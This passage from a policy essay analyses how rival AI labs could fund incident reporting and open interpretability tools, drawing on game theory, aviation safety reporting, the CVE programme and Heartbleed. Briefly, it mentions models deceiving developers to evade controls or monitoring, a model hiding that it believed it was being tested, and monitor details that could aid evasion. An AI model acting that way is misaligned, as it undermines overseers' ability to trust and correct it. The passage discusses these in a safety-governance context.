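| None | 10 | −6 | 10 |
| Immunity only | 6 | −2 | 14 |
| Confidentiality only | 5 | −1 | 15 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 19 |

In this example, a selfish lab reports only if it gets both protections. Even then, it does not report if its rivalry weight is above 0.75, because each rival gains 4.

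It is also hard to keep reports confidential when there are only five labs. Staff might have to remove technical details that would reveal which lab had the accident. If that halves the report's value to 2 per lab, the reporting lab still gains 1, but the five together gain only 9.

A reporting duty instead penalizes labs for not reporting. If the authorities discover one in five unreported incidents, the fine has to exceed 30 units when the lab has no protection, but only 5 when its name stays secret. Both figures would be lower if the lab also lost customers when caught. A bonus of just over 6 units per report would work too, though it would encourage labs to report trivial incidents.

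### Security information shared between competitors

Companies have faced the same problem with computer security for decades. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of what they learn to share. Sharing costs nothing in the model, yet the firms still fail to share.

In the simplest version, what a firm learns from its partner replaces its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend 10 alone. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only about 6.7 to be equally secure. But if one firm shares nothing while its partner still shares half, the partner has to spend 10 and the firm only 5. Sharing less forces the partner to do more of its own work, half of which the firm can then use. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without extra incentives neither firm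 will share anything.

Sharing can also make firms less secure. In one of their examples, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises by about 4%. The firm is better off because it saves more than it expects to lose, but its customers may not benefit.

As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses, less a fixed rebate, so that each has a reason to minimise their combined losses. AI labs couldn't easily use this scheme, because nobody can calculate the expected losses and the worst losses might be too large for any company to pay.

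The model leaves out rivalry. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) includes it and finds that sharing is worth more in highly competitive industries, although one would expect rivalry to make firms share even less. In that paper's model, security spending and shared information increase demand for the firms' products, so helping a rival does less harm. Kjell Hausken found in 2007 that firms share information only when an attack on one also endangers the other. Labs should therefore be more willing to report failures that could discredit the whole industry than failures that embarrass only one company.

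There is little evidence on actual behaviour. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and less than 10% said they told their industry's information-sharing centre.

In 2015 Congress protected companies from lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. That protection wasn't enough to sustain sharing through the government's own exchange. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor had stopped taking part.

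The protection could also expire. It lapsed briefly in 2025 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). The current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities want the protection to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A lab deciding whether to disclose a failure needs to know that its protection will outlast any lawsuit.

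### How American aviation gets its reports

In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood air traffic control and flew into a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their company, but NASA (2021) notes that there was no mechanism for telling other airlines.

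The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA pays its director. NASA (2017) says this arrangement protects the programme's independence.

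Two analysts read each report within five working days, and may phone the reporter for details. Staff then return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and destroy the original. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out when the FAA will waive a fine or suspension:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
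- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The FAA can still record that the person broke a rule. Pilots have a strong reason to report honest mistakes but gain nothing by confessing to deliberate violations.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, for a total of more than two million. It also sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could fix the problems, such as airports. The growth in reports shows that people trust the system, but it doesn't measure how much safer the system has made flying.

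Most of these reporters are individuals protecting their own licences, whereas labs are companies with sales to protect. The nearest equivalent for AI would let engineers as well as their employers report, so that a lab couldn't count on an incident staying hidden. The FAA also runs programmes jointly with airlines and usually a labour union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 of them at 262 operators. A lab, its staff and a regulator could set up a similar programme, but the United States has no agency that licenses AI developers and could offer to waive their penalties.

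### Records from the news and reports from labs

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection of AI failures, doesn't depend on labs. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, launched it in 2020, using aviation and software security as models. Another non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it with support from funders including UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation. Anyone can submit an incident, but most of its more than 1,000 entries are based on news stories.

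The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which its member governments fund, has run an incident monitor since 2023. Its software searches the news for AI incidents and sorts them by type. This method is cheap and covers many countries, but the monitor's count may rise only because journalists are writing more about AI.

A database built from news stories has to raise money, but it avoids the harder problem of getting labs to report their own incidents. It also misses most of what labs could learn from one another. An attack on another company, such as the one on Hugging Face, is hard to keep quiet, but a lab can easily say nothing about an agent that it stopped in time. Journalists also rarely get the technical details that would let another lab find the same fault.

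The Frontier Model Forum's members do exchange information of that kind. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that every member had signed the agreement. It covers attempts to break into or manipulate models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, which makes it a little less risky to help a competitor.

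The Forum's progress update of February 2026, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and used shared information to develop tests for dangerous prompts. It gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether each member sent one useful report or hundreds.

The Forum could publish the number of reports each year and how many members filed at least one, without naming members. It also plans to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. Those companies should have to contribute reports in return, because members may hold back their own if they see outsiders receive reports without contributing any.

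| | Who supplies the information | Who pays | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mostly journalists, through public submissions | Grants and donations | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | Journalists, through automatic searches | Mainly governments | Anyone |
| Forum agreement | Member labs | Member labs | Member labs |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other staff | Two government agencies | Anyone, with names removed |

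### When one payer almost stopped

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each known software flaw a unique number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw in the same way. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds it. Security teams around the world use the catalogue for free.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE said its funding to run the CVE programme, a database of software vulnerabilities, would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that the old records would stay online but that MITRE would add no new ones. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). By then, some members of the programme's board had announced a new CVE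 Foundation to take it over, citing long-standing worries about depending on a single government.

The contract was small for the number of companies that relied on it. Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying* reports that it was worth $40 million and that the foundation had found more than enough funding to replace it. But the other users had never needed to pay, so they had no funding arrangement ready when the only payer hesitated.

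The funding is more secure now. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) was told that funding would not lapse in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources and a board member, that CISA used to fund the programme with leftover money and now gives it a protected place in the budget. MITRE has refused to show the contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has launched its own numbering system, which reduces dependence on the US government but may leave some flaws with two numbers.

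Congress may give the programme a firmer basis through a planned amendment that would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August officials were warning against rules that would make the programme hard to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*), and neither the amendment nor such rules would add a second funder.

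An AI incident database should have several funders from the start. If it has only one, and that funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing each year, the database has a 10% chance of losing all its income. With three independent funders facing the same odds, there is a 27% chance of losing at least one, but only a 0.1% chance of losing all three in the same year. The labs could pay a third of the costs and a government and a foundation the rest, and the database could keep a year's costs in reserve. Anyone should also be free to copy the public records, so that another organisation can continue the database if the first one closes.

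### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

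- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

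Only the last covers a near miss. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Its protection for employees who report dangers may discourage silence more than the fines do.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size could deter providers from hiding incidents even if the Commission discovered few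 of the hidden ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less voluntarily if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. It recommends a legal duty to report clearly defined incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. The Forum represents companies that would have to comply, so it has an interest in narrow duties, but the worked example supports its reasoning. If regulators can use a shared report against the lab that filed it, the lab again faces the 4 units of legal cost.

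Experience in aviation suggests that mandatory and voluntary reporting can support each other. US airlines must report accidents to the government, and the confidential system handles lesser events. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents, but kept their reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year. Because the law introduced the duty and the protections together, we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

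Neither AI law guarantees that other labs will learn what happened. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. A joint fund could fill this gap by requiring members to send one another any incident report they must file by law, with names and trade secrets removed. The lab will already have written the report and accepted the legal risk, so sharing a copy should cost it far less than the original 10 units.

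## Paying for open interpretability tools

A language model stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret by reading them. Interpretability tools turn these numbers into something a researcher can check. For example, the software library TransformerLens lets a researcher record the activations at any point in a model, change them and see the effect on the output. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features, many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as Texas. Circuit tracing links features into a diagram of the steps between a question and an answer.

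In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram suggests that the model gets there by way of Texas. The model answered Albany, the capital of New York, when researchers suppressed the Texas step, and Sacramento when they added a feature for California. Lin calls this strong evidence for the diagram, though not proof.

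Any number of labs can run the same code, so one good release can serve them all. The trained parts transfer less well. An autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma won't work on Claude's activations, so Anthropic would have to pay to train its own.

### The volunteer's dilemma

When one release is enough for every lab, each can hope that another will make it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a tool costs 10 units to build and is worth 40 to each of the five labs, and they all decide at the same time whether to build it. A lab that builds the tool gains 30, so it would rather build than go without, but it gains 40 if another lab builds it.

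It is stable for one lab to build while the other four stay out, but nothing in the game determines which lab that should be. If the labs are alike and can't talk, the only equilibrium that treats them equally has each one choosing at random. Call the chance that a lab stays out *q*. Building earns 30 for certain, and staying out earns 40 unless the other four also stay out. The two choices are equally good when 40 × (1 − *q*⁴) = 30, which gives:

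*q* = (10 ÷ 40)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71

All five then stay out with probability *q*⁵, or about 18%. The result depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit and the number of players, as *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) sets out.

| Labs | Chance that each stays out | Chance that nobody builds | Chance that two or more build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 56% |
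| 5 | 71% | 18% | 46% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% | 43% |

Here, labs are more likely to duplicate a tool than to leave it unbuilt. Together, the five labs expect to gain 150 units if each decides at random whether to build, but 190 if one lab builds and the others know it. A fund that only decided which lab builds would therefore be worth 40 units per tool, four times the tool's cost.

Rivalry makes the problem worse. If a lab knows nobody else will build the tool, its payoff is 30 − 40β from building and zero from not building, where β is its rivalry weight. It therefore stops volunteering once β is above 0.75. The rough estimate of β for five firms selling the same product was 0.8, which is above that threshold.

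Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often end up with no volunteer, but *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments typically don't find this. An organiser therefore has little reason to turn away a sixth lab for fear that the others will hold back.

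One explanation is that some people want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017, *Let Me, or Let George?*) gave $10 to all but one member of each group. One volunteer, who gave up either $1 or $4, was enough to help the member left out. People who wanted to be the one to help could volunteer immediately, before the clock started. When volunteering cost $1, about 22% did this anonymously and 36% did it when the experimenters would announce who had paid. At $4 the shares were 15% and 19%, too close to show that recognition made a difference.

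If each of the five labs had a 22% chance of being this eager, there would be a 71% chance of finding at least one. At 15%, the chance falls to 56%. Public credit may be enough to get a cheap tool built, but an expensive one probably needs money as well.

### Who built the tools, and who paid

The interpretability library TransformerLens has run on very little money. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked donors on the crowdfunding site Manifund (2025) for $10,000 to work on it for two months, and said $30,000 would fund him for the rest of the year. One supporter noted that more than 500 public code projects relied on the library, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens and now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, funded the two months and disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit.

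Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can explore features and use them to steer models. It lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic among its supporters but gives no amounts. It hosts work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, so three of Anthropic's competitors use a site that Anthropic helps fund.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large set of autoencoders for the company's own open models. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the second edition, released in December 2025, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Even when a tool is released for free, other people may have to pay for the computing needed to build on it or use it. Neuronpedia's developers planned 40 million pages showing what the features in the first edition respond to, and they requested a grant through Manifund to cover the computing. Users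 also pay for computing, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends smaller versions for circuit tracing because the cost can grow very large.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software from a project led by participants in its Fellows programme, working with the non-profit Decode Research. Within about two months, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI had joined them in extending it. Lin says four teams divided up the work on eleven designs for one component. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that players can't agree on who does what, but these researchers did so without a formal fund.

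The National Deep Inference Fabric is a publicly funded computing service for studying the insides of large models. The US National Science Foundation gave it $9 million, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*.

| Tool | Main builder | Known money | Sign of use across labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda, then independent maintainers | Requests of $10,000 to $30,000 | Code from Meta, METR and Apollo Research relies on it |
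| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer | Grants of undisclosed size | Hosts releases from at least four large developers |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | No published cost | Neuronpedia hosts it for anyone to explore |
| Circuit-tracing software | Anthropic Fellows and Decode Research | No published cost | Google DeepMind, Goodfire and EleutherAI helped extend it |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Northeastern University | $9 million in public money | Works with Neuronpedia; built mainly for academic research |

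### Why a lab releases a tool, or keeps it

Releasing a tool can lead to improvements in it. Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for reading which concepts a model represents partway through its computation. A separately published variant, the R-lens, worked better than the original in a model's early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a third version from the Fellows programme, also with public code, that includes the R-lens improvement. Releases also help with recruitment. The newsletter in which Lin announced the joint circuit-tracing work also advertised a fellowship with Nanda that was open to people with no experience.

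The most obvious cost of open-sourcing a tool is staff time. Lin says in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that his team paused most major changes for two months to prepare its code for release. He also expects the code to support projects "both safety-related and not". Some of those projects could make a competitor's models more capable.

Suppose a lab has already built a tool for its own use, and preparing it for release takes 2 units of staff time. If the tool is worth 40 units to each rival and the lab's rivalry weight is zero, 2 units' worth of reputation or outside help will make up for that time. If the weight is just 0.25, the lab needs 12 units' worth. Paying for the engineers' time may therefore do little to persuade a lab that worries about its competitors.

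Labs can limit what they give away by releasing a method without opening their own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method Anthropic's researchers use to translate activations into plain text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models. Rivals get a useful tool and Claude's activations stay private, but outsiders can't use the release to check the findings about Claude.

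Investors may also fund tools, but the benefit to everyone else is less certain. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as an investor in Goodfire, which has published autoencoders for a Meta model. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. A buyer couldn't take back code already released under an open licence, but it could stop new releases.

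### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to give a complete explanation of neural networks. It now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a lab learns less from reading their output. Another is the need to find out why models have misbehaved.

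This could reduce what the team shares. A general method for tracing circuits works on many models, but a monitor tuned to Claude is mostly useful to Anthropic. Publishing the monitor's details might also help someone evade it. An investigation of an incident may depend on confidential records.

But such a change needn't end open releases. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), and released Gemma Scope 2 the same month. Anthropic's Fellows were still publishing code in October 2026, after Anthropic's team had made much of its shift.

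The same pressures also make a good tool more valuable to every lab. If its value rises from 40 to 80 while its cost stays at 10, the chance that nobody builds it falls from 18% to 7%. Tools that take years to become useful, or that no team needs for its next model, are probably at greater risk of not being built, so a joint fund should consider them first.

### Keeping a tool working

A lab can announce a new tool, but few people notice fixes to old ones. Maintenance also never ends, because developers keep releasing new models. In older versions of TransformerLens, maintainers had to rebuild each new type of model inside the library. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this the biggest problem users faced and says requests for missing models kept growing. The new version wraps a model's existing code instead and supports 48 model designs, but each new design still needs an adapter.

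Jonah Larson became the main maintainer in February 2026, when Meyer needed to step back. Meyer writes in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had started part-time. Other tools also depend on a few people. In July, Neuronpedia thanked one researcher for keeping the circuit-tracing software up to date.

If upkeep had the same costs and benefits as building, and the five labs again chose at random each year whether to pay, the chance of five years without a gap would be only 38%. The labs need to agree on who pays for several years at a time, rather than deciding every year.

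Rival companies have jointly funded open software before, though only after a scare. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption software that protected much of the internet. Within weeks, 13 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Facebook, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a new Core Infrastructure Initiative, according to an Ars Technica report carried by MacSurfer. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, which ran the initiative, said most agreed before he had finished asking, but admitted that they should have done it three years earlier.

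The minimum seems to have become the standard payment. Thirteen companies paying it for three years would give $3.9 million. In May the Linux Foundation (2014) announced five more backers, which would bring the total to $5.4 million, exactly the figure in eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed*. By 2015 commitments had reached only about $5.5 million, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015). A flat minimum got rivals to agree quickly, but they probably also learned from it how little they could give.

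Even so, the money was enough for OpenSSL to hire two full-time developers, according to domain-b's *Open SSL Project receives funding from the new Core Infrastructure Initiative* (2014). The initiative also paid for security audits and testing equipment. Its backers all relied on the same software and didn't compete over it, so their rivalry weight for this work was probably low.

Later funding followed a similar pattern. The Open Source Security Foundation took over the initiative's work in 2020. Microsoft and Google put $5 million into its Alpha-Omega project in early 2022, weeks after the disclosure of a serious flaw in the logging software Log4j. Two years later, somebody hid a back door in the compression tool xz after gaining the trust of its overstretched volunteer maintainer, which shows that relying on one overworked person can compromise security as well as cause delays.

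By 2026 companies were also helping to maintain open-source tools in other ways. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a service that searches open-source projects for security flaws if their maintainers opt in. The team behind llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, joined the company Hugging Face to secure the project's future, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Joining a company gives maintainers a salary but makes the tool dependent on one employer's priorities.

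Interpretability researchers shouldn't wait to seek funding for their tools until a failure like Heartbleed, the 2014 OpenSSL bug that led technology companies to fund OpenSSL's maintenance. A faulty interpretability tool might wrongly reassure a lab that a model is safe, and people might never trace the resulting accident back to the tool.

### What to pay for building and for upkeep

Before funding a new tool, the fund should check whether a lab is already building one. If so, the fund should offer that lab a fixed payment to release and document the tool, and name the lab publicly. If not, it should commission one builder and collect pledges only if they cover the price. In the example, each lab pays 2 units and gains 38, compared with the 30 it could expect from leaving the choice to chance. The fund should hold back part of the payment until people outside the builder's team have run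 the tool on another model.

Some tools need several teams working on them at once, and a team that volunteers may waste its effort if too few others join. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) argues for a reward that the volunteers divide among themselves. The fund could offer such a reward, but signing a contract with each team before work starts would remove more of the risk.

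To fund upkeep, labs need to pay equal dues for at least three years to a non-profit that employs the maintainers. If five labs each paid the Heartbleed fund's minimum of $100,000 a year, they would raise $500,000 a year. That would cover eight people at the rate Meyer asked for, but two or three is more realistic because experienced engineers can earn far more at a lab. For each important tool, the fund should pay at least two people who know it. It should also ask any member that releases an open model to supply a working adapter on the same day, since that lab knows the model best and can build the adapter most cheaply.
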